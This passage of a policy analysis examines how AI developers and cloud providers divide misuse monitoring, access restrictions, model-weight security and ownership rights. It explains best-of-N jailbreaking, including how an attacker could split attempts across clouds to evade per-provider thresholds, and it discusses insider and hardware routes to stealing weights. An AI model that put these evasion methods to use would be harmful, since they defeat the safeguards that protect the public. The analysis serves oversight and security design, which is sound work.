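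A partner relying on the old policy could assume that Anthropic would withhold a model if the required safeguards were not ready. Amazon did not need to decide when Claude was too dangerous to sell, because Anthropic had promised to decide first and bear the cost. Now Anthropic might offer Amazon such a model, having judged that releasing it is justified because rivals are about to release something similar. That judgement might be reasonable, but Amazon may want to check it.

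None of the partners is known to have had a right to prevent the change. Anthropic wrote the policy, addressed it to the public and could amend it without asking them. The timing also shows how little a partner in a long contract can rely on a voluntary policy. Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic and sell Claude in November 2025, three months before Anthropic dropped the commitment, and its compute agreement runs to 2033.

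The partners may not have minded the change. A unilateral pause would have interrupted their sales and could have reduced Anthropic's ability to pay for compute, so investors had reason to see a pause as a risk. Google agreed to buy more of Anthropic's shares in March 2026, a month after the change.

A partner that wanted to keep the assurance would have to put it in the contract. The simplest way would be to attach the safety policy in force at signing and require the partner's consent to weaken it. Anthropic would probably resist that, because nobody knows which safeguards will make sense in 2033 and each of three partners could hold up a sensible revision. A narrower term would require Anthropic to notify its partners before it weakened the policy, and to show them its test results for any model above a threshold. Each partner could then use this information to decide separately, rather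 than jointly with the others, whether to host that model, and could refuse without breaching its own contract.

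## Hosted models: who sets the rules, watches for misuse and acts on it

When a model is sold through a cloud, someone has to set rules for customers, look for misuse and cut off offenders. Developers and cloud providers divide this work differently for almost every combination of model and cloud. The rules are mostly public because customers have to agree to them, so outsiders can check them more easily than the contracts between the companies.

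### One request, from sign-up to suspension

A small software company that wants to use Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, through Amazon Bedrock starts by opening an AWS account. Amazon controls the account, the billing and the login details, so any identity check at this point is Amazon's job. Anthropic can make its own check later, because the terms collected in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* require Claude customers to cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity. Unlike a strict know-your-customer (KYC) rule, these terms do not oblige anyone to establish who a customer is before that customer first uses the model.

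A company that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock accepts two sets of rules. Anthropic is the seller, and its terms bind the customer to its Usage Policy. AWS's Responsible AI Policy also covers other companies' models, and it forbids uses such as deliberate disinformation and the sexual exploitation of children. Anthropic and AWS could therefore both object to the same misuse.

When the company's software sends a request, a classifier may stop it before the model answers. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Anthropic applies real-time safety classifiers to all Fable traffic, whichever cloud the customer uses, according to its *Covered Models*. Amazon also checks for images that appear to show child sexual abuse, and may block them and report them to the authorities.

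If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. Claude's refusal training is in its weights, so it comes with the model on every cloud. AWS tells public-sector customers that refusals vary between model families and versions, so a customer who switches models within Bedrock also switches safeguards. Another filter may then check the answer. Amazon's image check covers outputs too, and on Azure, Microsoft filters prompts to OpenAI's models and the models' answers.

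Amazon keeps every Fable prompt and answer for up to 30 days and runs automated tools over them, according to the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon's staff may read whatever a classifier flags. Amazon can then email the customer for an explanation, and it may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or does not reply. Anthropic can also suspend the customer once it "reasonably believes" the customer is violating its policy.

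The contract lets Anthropic enforce these terms against the customer. The customer owes the duty to Anthropic, a violation can lead to suspension, and the customer must cover any judgment against Anthropic if a third party sues over the misuse. The contract limits most damages to twelve months' fees, but that limit does not apply to third-party claims. The weak point is checking compliance, because Amazon does not give Anthropic the prompts and Anthropic has to rely on what Amazon or the customer tells it.

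### The same models on other clouds

Microsoft treats OpenAI's models and Anthropic's in opposite ways. It sells OpenAI's models itself, under its own terms. Microsoft promises customers that their prompts and the models' answers are not available to OpenAI, and that the models on Azure do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft also uses its own content filters and abuse detection. If the system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the models' answers for review. Automated tools, including AI models, review the sample first, and Microsoft employees look at it if necessary.

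When customers buy Claude through Azure, Anthropic still does most of the work of setting rules, watching for misuse and acting on it. Customers can choose a version that runs on Azure's infrastructure or one that runs on Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anthropic operates both and reviews the content that its safety systems flag. The Fable model is available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Microsoft calls Anthropic the "data processor", a legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. If a business uses GPT and Claude through the same Azure account, Microsoft's staff may review its suspicious GPT requests while Anthropic's staff review its suspicious Claude requests.

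On its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Google Cloud designates some outside models as "Advanced AI", including all versions of Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, and keeps logs of every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. Before customers can switch these models on for a project, they must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which permits automated review and, where necessary, human review.

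Under the addendum, a company that resells an Advanced AI model to customers outside Google's standard terms must also impose equivalent duties on them and give Google "enforceable third party beneficiary rights". Google can therefore enforce the reseller's contracts with these customers without having signed them, which outsiders ordinarily cannot do. The addendum does not require resellers to give the same right to the model's developer or to people whom misuse might harm.

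Google monitors its own comparable model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), less closely than Fable and Astra. It keeps Argon's logs inside the customer's environment and by default exempts customers with a Master Agreement, a separately signed contract with Google Cloud, from human review. For Fable and Astra, Google stores the logs outside the customer's account and may have people read them. Anthropic and OpenAI may have asked for closer monitoring than Google requires for its own model, or Google may vet Argon's customers more carefully before giving them access.

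The table covers Fable and OpenAI's recent GPT models. Older models often have lighter rules. For example, Amazon stores nothing from requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

| Model and cloud | Whose usage rules bind the customer | What the cloud or developer keeps | Whether the developer gets the prompts | Who can avoid retention or review | Text filter on by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | Anthropic's and Amazon's | Everything, up to 30 days | No | Eligible large customers, for now | Anthropic's |
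| GPT on Bedrock | Amazon's, plus any OpenAI adds | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | No | Eligible customers, on request | Not stated |
| Claude Fable on Google | Anthropic's and Google's | Everything, up to 30 days | Sources conflict | Projects Anthropic approves | Anthropic's |
| GPT Astra on Google | Google's, plus any OpenAI adds | Everything, up to 30 days | Unclear; developers' tools may analyse the logs | Projects OpenAI approves, if it offers this | Not stated |
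| Claude Fable on Foundry | Anthropic's | Everything, 30 days | Yes | Eligible large customers, for now | Anthropic's |
| GPT on Foundry | Microsoft's | A sample, after signs of abuse | No | Managed customers Microsoft approves | Microsoft's |

The published rules for Fable on Google contradict one another. Google's monitoring rules require Fable 5 customers to enable data sharing with Anthropic. But according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google Cloud also promises elsewhere that it does not share prompts with third parties, even for partner models. The sharing rule may be left over from June 2026, when Amazon had a similar one, or Anthropic may inspect the data without removing it from Google's systems. A hospital would need to know which is true before deciding whether it can lawfully send patient records to Fable.

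Under Google's rules for Advanced AI, "Google and Model Providers" use automated tools to analyse the logs. OpenAI might therefore use its own tools to look for misuse of GPT on Google's cloud, although it receives no prompts from Azure.

### What the developer cannot see

Businesses often buy models through a cloud provider because they already trust the provider with their data and do not want to send it to another company. But when a provider promises not to share prompts with the developer, the developer cannot study how people misuse its model on that provider's platform. Anthropic has probably seen more attempts to trick Claude than anyone else, but Amazon's reviewers have to recognise those attempts on Bedrock.

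Until recently the gap was wider. In April 2026, according to an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's checks were fully automated. Amazon did not store prompts or let anyone read them, and it might share only anonymised classifier metrics with a developer. Anthropic could perhaps have learned from these what share of requests looked violent, but not what the requests said or which customers sent them.

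Automated checks on single requests miss attacks that show up only across many requests. Anthropic's example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. Suppose each variation has a 1 in 300 chance of success, independent of the others. An attacker who sends 600 of them has about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Nearly all of those requests fail, and a filter that checks each one separately would not detect the pattern, which a reviewer with a month of logs would see at once.

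Splitting the attack across clouds makes it harder to spot. If each provider investigates an account after 250 similar prompts, the attacker can send 200 through Bedrock, 200 through Google and 200 through Foundry without triggering an investigation. Anthropic could find the pattern if it had all three sets of logs. It has the Foundry logs but not the Bedrock logs, and it is unclear whether it has access to Google's.

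### Anthropic's attempt to get the data

Anthropic tried to close this gap on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and its restricted sister model, Mythos 5. It required that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days on every cloud. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Bedrock customers could use the models only if they let Amazon send this data to Anthropic, where people might review it. AWS told customers that by choosing this setting they were instructing it to "retain and share data with model providers". For all earlier models, the data had stayed within Amazon's systems.

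Critics objected that this removed the main reason to use Bedrock. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* argued that without that boundary, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Microsoft also objected to the retention policy, and that Anthropic would keep content for up to two years if its classifiers flagged a violation.

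Anthropic acknowledged in its September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that the policy also caused problems for many of its customers. A business that gives another company access to its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

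By November, Amazon no longer shared the data. AWS's *Data retention* describes the sharing option as "legacy" and says that choosing it sends nothing to the developer. To use Fable, a customer must instead let Amazon keep its prompts and answers and review them if necessary. Amazon blocks requests from customers whose settings forbid this, so a business needs an exemption to use the model without the monitoring.

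Amazon says it reviews content flagged by a classifier because the model's developer, Anthropic, requires human review "as a condition of access". This is one of the few published signs that a cloud provider owes a developer a safety duty. The duty may be loose, because Amazon describes flagged traffic as subject only to "potential human review", which could let it decide how much its staff read.

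Anthropic would also find it hard to tell whether Amazon was doing the job well, since it does not receive the conversations. It could ask for statistics or an audit, if the contract allows that. If Amazon reviewed nothing, Anthropic's strongest response would presumably be to withdraw Fable from Bedrock. That would be expensive for Anthropic, because cloud marketplaces bring in nearly half its revenue.

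### Letting customers watch themselves

For organisations that cannot accept even this arrangement, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, developed with more than 100 customers and all three cloud providers. A customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the logs or the warning.

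This should work well against a thief who has stolen a company's login, because the company wants to catch the thief and knows better than Anthropic what its staff normally do. It is much weaker if the company's own managers are behind the misuse, since they may control what happens to the warning. In its announcement, Anthropic did not mention any duty on customers to report what they find. The risk is probably small at a large bank, which has its own compliance staff and regulators, but it would grow if Anthropic extended the scheme to companies it knew less well.

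The scheme was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so eligible customers received a temporary exemption. Until 31 December 2026, they can use Fable on Bedrock with no data retention, while smaller customers have to accept 30 days of retention. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check the exempt customers' requests, but nobody can search the previous month's requests for patterns of misuse.

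Other exemptions also favour large customers. With Google's ordinary models, only customers on the standard online terms are subject to prompt logging for abuse monitoring, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. On Azure, any customer can adjust how strict the filters are, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them partly or fully off or to modify abuse monitoring. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Some advanced models may have stricter conditions.

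Exempting large customers from human review is sensible because a cloud provider knows them well and they have more to lose from a scandal. But Microsoft has acknowledged that detection may be less accurate without human review, and anyone who steals an exempt customer's login also gets the exemption. As a partial remedy, automated checks may continue, and if they find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

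### What cloud providers know about their customers

Cloud providers hold much of the evidence of misuse that prompts don't show. They know who pays for an account and which other services it uses. Suppose a customer using Claude through Amazon's cloud asks it to design a login page that resembles a bank's. The customer might be a web designer working for the bank. But if the same account also rents servers that send a million emails in the bank's name, the request looks much more suspicious, and Amazon is better placed than Anthropic to connect the request to the emails.

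Some of this information reaches the developer. When a customer buys Claude through Foundry, Microsoft gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and transaction records, including usage. Anthropic can combine these with the content its safety systems flag. On Bedrock, Amazon keeps most of the evidence.

Identity records are much less useful when somebody steals a login, because the name and bank card belong to the victim. Anthropic reported in September that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this was hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Its Bedrock terms make customers responsible for everything done through their accounts and require them to report break-ins promptly. This gives customers a reason to guard their passwords, but the reporting requirement does not help when they have not noticed the theft.

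Cloud providers also know little about the people who use their customers' products. Amazon knows that DoorDash uses Claude through Bedrock, but it may not know who is speaking to DoorDash's voice assistant. Anthropic's terms hold the customer responsible for its users. This rule makes sense if the customer is honest and pays attention, because DoorDash can identify a troublesome caller far more easily than Amazon or Anthropic can.

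The company that watches for misuse also needs a reason to act on it. At the average fee Anthropic paid Amazon and Google in 2025, suspending a Claude customer who spends $1 million a year would cost the cloud provider about $160,000 in fees and Anthropic the other $840,000. Amazon would therefore lose less revenue than Anthropic if a strict review of Fable's customers led to suspensions.

With GPT on Azure, Microsoft monitors the customers and keeps all the revenue, so it would lose the full $1 million by suspending the customer. OpenAI could recommend a suspension without losing direct revenue, and would have a reputation to protect, but it never sees the prompts. Microsoft still has good reasons to remove criminals, including its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. Its financial incentive to act is weakest when a customer is large, profitable and only somewhat suspicious.

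### Limiting who gets the model

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing which customers get access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations. It has since released three more Mythos models, each limited to approved partners.

These limits matter because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A customer who obtained Mythos would have at least the same abilities without those safeguards.

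The same limits apply across clouds, so a customer Anthropic has turned down should not be able to get Mythos from Google or Microsoft instead. Anthropic tells anyone who wants access to contact its account team. The cloud providers then apply their own controls. Google treats every version of Mythos as Advanced AI, which involves logging. In June, Amazon applied the same data-sharing rule to Mythos 5 as to Fable 5, but three days after the two models were released, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw them.

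On Foundry, Anthropic runs Mythos on its own infrastructure and tells customers to log in with identity tokens. Customers of other Claude models can use an API key, which works like a password for software. A stolen key may work until somebody notices and cancels it, whereas a token typically expires after an hour. A thief could still do damage by breaking into the system that issues the tokens.

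An approved list is easier to enforce than a usage policy. Amazon, Google or Microsoft can check whether an account is on the list without reading any prompts, so the limit does not conflict with their privacy promises. A breach is also easy to define, because an account is either approved or not. But monitoring is still necessary, because the list does not show what an approved partner's employees do with the model. The list also keeps the model from organisations that might have used it well. The financial technology company FIS has tested Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. A small company outside the programme would need the same protection but could not test its systems with those models.

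OpenAI has adopted a similar approach. In August 2026 Amazon announced two OpenAI cybersecurity services on Bedrock for eligible customers only. One offers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is trained for security work, and the other offers the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defenders. Google likewise applies its Advanced AI rules to some Claude Opus and Sonnet models only when customers use them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In these cases, what a model will do for a customer increasingly depends on who the customer is, so identity checks once used mostly for billing become a safeguard against attacks.

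### Checks that would work across companies

Someone suspended by Amazon can try Google next, and the published terms do not require Amazon to warn Google. The main arrangement for sharing such warnings is between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models.

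An agreement like this is best suited to warnings about attack methods. If Microsoft discovered a new way to trick GPT, it could describe the method to Anthropic without revealing which customer had used it. Sharing the customer's name or prompts would be much harder, because Microsoft has promised to keep them private. Such a warning can help every member improve its filters, but it does not stop the same attacker from opening another account.

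Microsoft proposed a more ambitious system in its December 2026 policy paper. It wants governments to expand "risk-based" KYC measures, which focus on the customers who could do the most harm. Providers would try to identify anyone who obtains enough compute to train a frontier model or special access to high-risk capabilities. They would also find out who ultimately controls that access and watch for signs that an account has been compromised or its owner is evading the rules.

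These checks would go well beyond what most customers face now. To accept Google's addendum, a user only has to confirm that they are authorised to act for their organisation. Under Microsoft's proposal, a provider would have to identify a company's real owner, even if the company had a respectable name. It would also have to keep checking after the account was open, which is the only way a KYC system could catch a stolen login.

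Microsoft also wants countries to agree on common minimum rules, including shared triggers for closer checks, so that customers cannot avoid them by choosing a provider in the country with the weakest rules. This would be harder on small cloud providers. Microsoft already has account teams for its large customers and could probably absorb the extra work, but a small provider might have to hire staff. Governments could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to very large purchases of compute and to models with restricted access.

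For now this is a request to governments, so nobody can hold Microsoft or its competitors to it. Microsoft could already adopt much of it by putting the checks into its customer terms and its agreements with developers. "Protected information sharing", as Microsoft calls it, is the part that most needs a law. Without one, a provider that named a suspended customer to competing providers could be sued for breaking its privacy promises, or for defamation if the suspicion was wrong.

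## Protecting model weights in a partner's data centres

Filters, logs and identity checks work only while a model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of them. A developer that runs its models on other companies' clouds therefore depends on those companies to prevent a theft that nobody could undo.

### Who could copy the weights

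A developer can encrypt its weights in storage or in transit between data centres. However, chips need the actual values to answer a request, so an ordinary server holds the weights unencrypted in memory while the model is running. On a partner's cloud, people the developer did not hire may be able to access that memory.

A cloud administrator may be able to log into the server or change the system that decides where a new copy of the model starts. Other engineers maintain the firmware, the basic software that starts a machine and controls its parts, and the developer's own monitoring might not detect a change to it. A technician can open the machine and attach equipment to it. Partners also lend each other staff, as the FTC found in at least one partnership. An engineer whose job is to make a model run faster may need to know its architecture, and a thief would need the same information.

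An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it, whether for money, for an employer or under pressure from a foreign government. Outsiders can also gain access by stealing an insider's login. Each cloud provider a developer adds brings more insiders whom the developer cannot vet, supervise or dismiss.

### What confidential computing can and cannot do

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted while a program is using it. When the server starts, its chip records a fingerprint of the software that is loading and signs the fingerprint with its built-in key. If the fingerprint matches the software the developer approved, the developer releases the key that unlocks the weights. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, so an administrator who copies the server's memory gets encrypted data.

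This is much better than a promise not to look, but a flaw in the approved software can still leak the weights from inside the protected area. An attacker with physical access and enough time may be able to tamper with the hardware or work out secrets from its power use. The developer also has to trust whoever designed the chip. Amazon and Google design some of the chips that run Claude, so Anthropic may be relying on protections designed by the same company it wants to keep out.

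Confidential computing does nothing about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. That requires only a customer account.

### What Anthropic promised

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These safeguards are meant for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons, including biological ones.

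The security half of ASL-3 in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, Anthropic's own employees and "corporate espionage teams". The commitment excluded governments that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other organisations with the resources of a state and the skill to exploit unknown software flaws.

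The same standard applied to models running on a partner's cloud, and Anthropic had to document how they met it. If it could not meet the standard even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights. That is an unusually severe consequence for a voluntary policy, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard.

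About a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. This is only partly reassuring, because a single thief could give everyone an unguarded model by publishing the weights.

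### The argument over cloud providers' staff

In November 2025 Habryka, the head of the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams from the companies that host Claude. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, so its weights were presumably in many ordinary data centres. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could let a team in, and that the team could alter the access logs or divert a new copy of the model to another machine. A competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights.

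Habryka did not expect such a theft. He estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought this estimate far too high, because the executives would risk prison and the company would risk much more than it could gain. Habryka replied that Anthropic had promised to withstand certain kinds of attacker, however unlikely an attack was.

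Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, wrote in reply that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the attack was outside the policy because of the May amendment on insiders. According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to the same amendment. The two answers are compatible, and together they suggest that Anthropic's clouds met a standard that did not cover this attack.

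Karnofsky then explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, so Anthropic's promise still includes stopping attacks by cloud employees who can reach the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such employees, although he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

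### Whether the argument holds

Habryka's reading of "insider", which leaves out cloud staff, is the better one. Anthropic defined the term in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and justified excluding insiders by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. Habryka estimated that counting cloud staff as insiders would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted Habryka's estimate and thought that most of the people excluded worked at Anthropic.

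Anthropic had a stronger defence that its employees did not use in the public exchange. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could plausibly be among the ten or so organisations the policy excluded for their exceptional resources. Anthropic's reason for that exclusion also applies to them, because companies that already build advanced AI would gain little ability to do harm from stealing Claude's weights.

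Habryka anticipated this defence and objected that the theft would not require an unknown software flaw, and that many more than ten organisations are as skilled as these three. The first objection is weak because the policy excluded organisations based on their capabilities, whatever method they use. The second is stronger, but Anthropic's figure of ten was only approximate. A fair reader could decide the question either way.

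The technical half of the argument is even less certain, because Habryka had to guess how Anthropic's partners protect their machines. For example, he thought it unlikely that Anthropic had access to cameras or to tamper-proof records of who had touched the machines. He also inferred from Claude's arrival on Microsoft Foundry that its weights were in Microsoft's data centres. But a cloud provider can sell a model that runs elsewhere, as Microsoft now does with the version of Claude that runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure.

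A commenter replied that Amazon had designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can access customers' data, and quoted a review by the security company NCC Group that had found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He added that Anthropic's paper on confidential computing had recommended measures that most data centres lacked. Both may be right, since a server can stop administrators from reading data through its software and still be vulnerable to attackers who take it apart.

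Habryka showed that Anthropic's promise was ambiguous and that outsiders could not check it, but did not establish a breach. Even a proven misreading would have had no consequences, because the policy let Anthropic's chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer settle any unintended ambiguity.

### How Anthropic changed the promise

Karnofsky said that he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major compute providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and published its first Risk Report. In the report, Anthropic again described ASL-3 as protection against corporate espionage but not against sophisticated insiders, and did not explain whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

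Anthropic's rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is much less detailed. It commits the company to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections and to publish updates. It drops the old criteria for audits and partners' clouds, and the promise to delete weights the company cannot protect.

Anthropic made a larger change for more powerful models. Its 2025 policy required security against theft by governments for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry but does not commit to reaching it alone. It plans instead to complete ambitious research projects on security. This change could soon matter, because Anthropic has told investors that it may be about to reach its current version of the capability threshold.

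The recommendation also suggests how to treat cloud providers that build their own models. Anthropic wrote that these companies would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights if a credible safety regime bound them all. Without such a regime, a cloud provider might still steal the weights it hosts for a competitor.

### How well the known safeguards fit a partner's cloud

One of the ten security controls Anthropic described in the February report limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Copying two terabytes of model weights, for example, would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits a second, but less than half an hour at 10 gigabits a second. The delay gives security staff time to notice the copying, but the limit would not slow a technician who copies the data directly from the hardware.

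Several other controls restrict Anthropic's own staff and anyone who steals their logins. For instance, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log into the systems that hold them. These controls are sensible defences against the most common kinds of break-in, but they are less useful against a cloud administrator who works on the infrastructure beneath Anthropic's accounts and does not need to log in through them.

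Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's second report. Anthropic warned that it was adding compute from providers whose security varied in quality. It also expected weights to become more tempting to steal as it closed off easier ways to copy its models' capabilities, such as distillation. It admitted that it could not stop the most capable government hackers and wrote that no other frontier developer could either. It described the same ten controls but redacted its caveats on six.

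In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key for models including Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and ended the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but Anthropic's own monitoring had not caught people at a partner company using a restricted model.

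### What outsiders have checked

| Claim | Who made it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's staff cannot reach customers' data on Nitro servers | Amazon | NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps |
| ASL-3 protections apply on every cloud | Anthropic's deputy head of information security | None cited |
| Anthropic's weights are protected against most non-state attackers | Anthropic | None named in the February report's section on weight security |
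| Anthropic follows its own policy's procedures | Anthropic | Roughly yearly review by a third party, which does not judge results |

NCC Group's review is the best of these checks, but it covered Amazon's system in general, not Google's or Microsoft's data centres. In February Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its programme with well-known security standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. An auditor can certify a company against these standards, but a certificate mainly shows that the company has suitable controls and follows them, not that the controls would stop a determined spy.

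Anthropic's 2025 policy had called for more demanding checks. The company expected independent experts to validate its assessment of the threats, test a sample of its controls and try to break in. It planned to share the findings with its managers but did not promise to publish them.

The current policy could eventually produce better public evidence. When a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic redacts important parts of the report, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewer could judge whether the caveats on weight security are serious, even if the public could not read them.

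### When the partner has a right to the weights

Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's weights, so it has no need to steal them. Confidential computing cannot protect weights from a partner that is entitled to the decryption key. OpenAI needs Microsoft to protect its own copies of the weights from everyone else, because a thief will target whichever company has weaker security.

When OpenAI and Microsoft announced their agreements of October 2025 and April 2026, they did not mention any duty to protect the model weights, nor a security standard, a right for OpenAI to inspect Microsoft's precautions or a deadline for reporting a theft. Their contract very probably contains at least a duty of confidentiality. Without one, OpenAI would have risked losing trade secret protection for its weights, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep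 it secret.

A duty of confidentiality would be enforceable, since Microsoft would owe it to OpenAI and a court could award damages for a breach. But a breach would be hard to detect, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place, and OpenAI has little chance of noticing a theft from Microsoft's servers unless Microsoft reports it. Microsoft has a strong reason to prevent a theft, because it sells the same models, but it might hesitate to report one that embarrassed its cloud business.

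A stronger contract would let OpenAI or an independent auditor check who can reach the weights and test the defences. It would also require Microsoft to report any suspected access within hours, because a copy may already be public by the time anyone proves a theft. The same terms would suit Anthropic's contracts with its cloud providers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to review major contracts for consistency with its policy, so the company should know whether its partners have agreed to similar terms.

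## Ownership and board rights: who can stop a release

Cloud providers own large stakes in the developers they supply, and an owner can sometimes stop a company from doing something that no contract forbids. But under the published terms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have few if any votes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Each developer has instead given some power to a body that is supposed to put the company's public mission ahead of profit.

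### What an investor can ask for

Voting shares let their holders elect directors and approve major changes such as a merger. Non-voting shares carry the same claim on profits without the votes. An investor may also get a seat on the board. The director who fills it has a vote but owes a legal duty to the company, not to the investor. A board observer attends meetings but cannot vote. If an investor has a consultation right, the company must ask for the investor's opinion but can ignore it. A right to advance notice is weaker still, although it gives the investor time to use any other leverage it has.

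Ownership and board rights don't ordinarily cover the release of a particular model. Shareholders don't vote on product launches, and directors usually leave those decisions to executives. A shareholder with enough votes could replace the directors, and the new directors could overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but by then the model might have been on sale for months.

A veto over specified decisions is more useful, and Microsoft had one at OpenAI. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 among the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*. Under the partnership agreement, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. These decisions included mergers, payments to partners and changes to the company's structure, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025. GeekWire's examples do not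 include releasing a model.

### What the cloud providers own

After that restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, held about 26 per cent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But only the Foundation can appoint directors, because it holds a special class of shares. OpenAI has since sold new shares to Amazon and others, so Microsoft's percentage has probably fallen.

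When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company and Google owned 13.4 per cent (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). At the offer price of $83, their stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. All these shares are non-voting. They generally become voting shares if Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so neither company can gain votes by keeping them.

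Both stakes are also capped. Nolan reported from court documents that a contract limits Google's to 15 per cent. Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all into shares, but it can convert them only while it owns no more than 12 per cent of Anthropic. This limit gives Anthropic little protection, because Amazon could have waived it for the listing, though it chose not to.

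Voting rights would be of little use to Amazon or Google anyway. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The public's shares carry the other 49.9 per cent. If the two companies could vote their shares on the same terms as the public, they would have about 14 per cent of the vote between them.

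### November 2023

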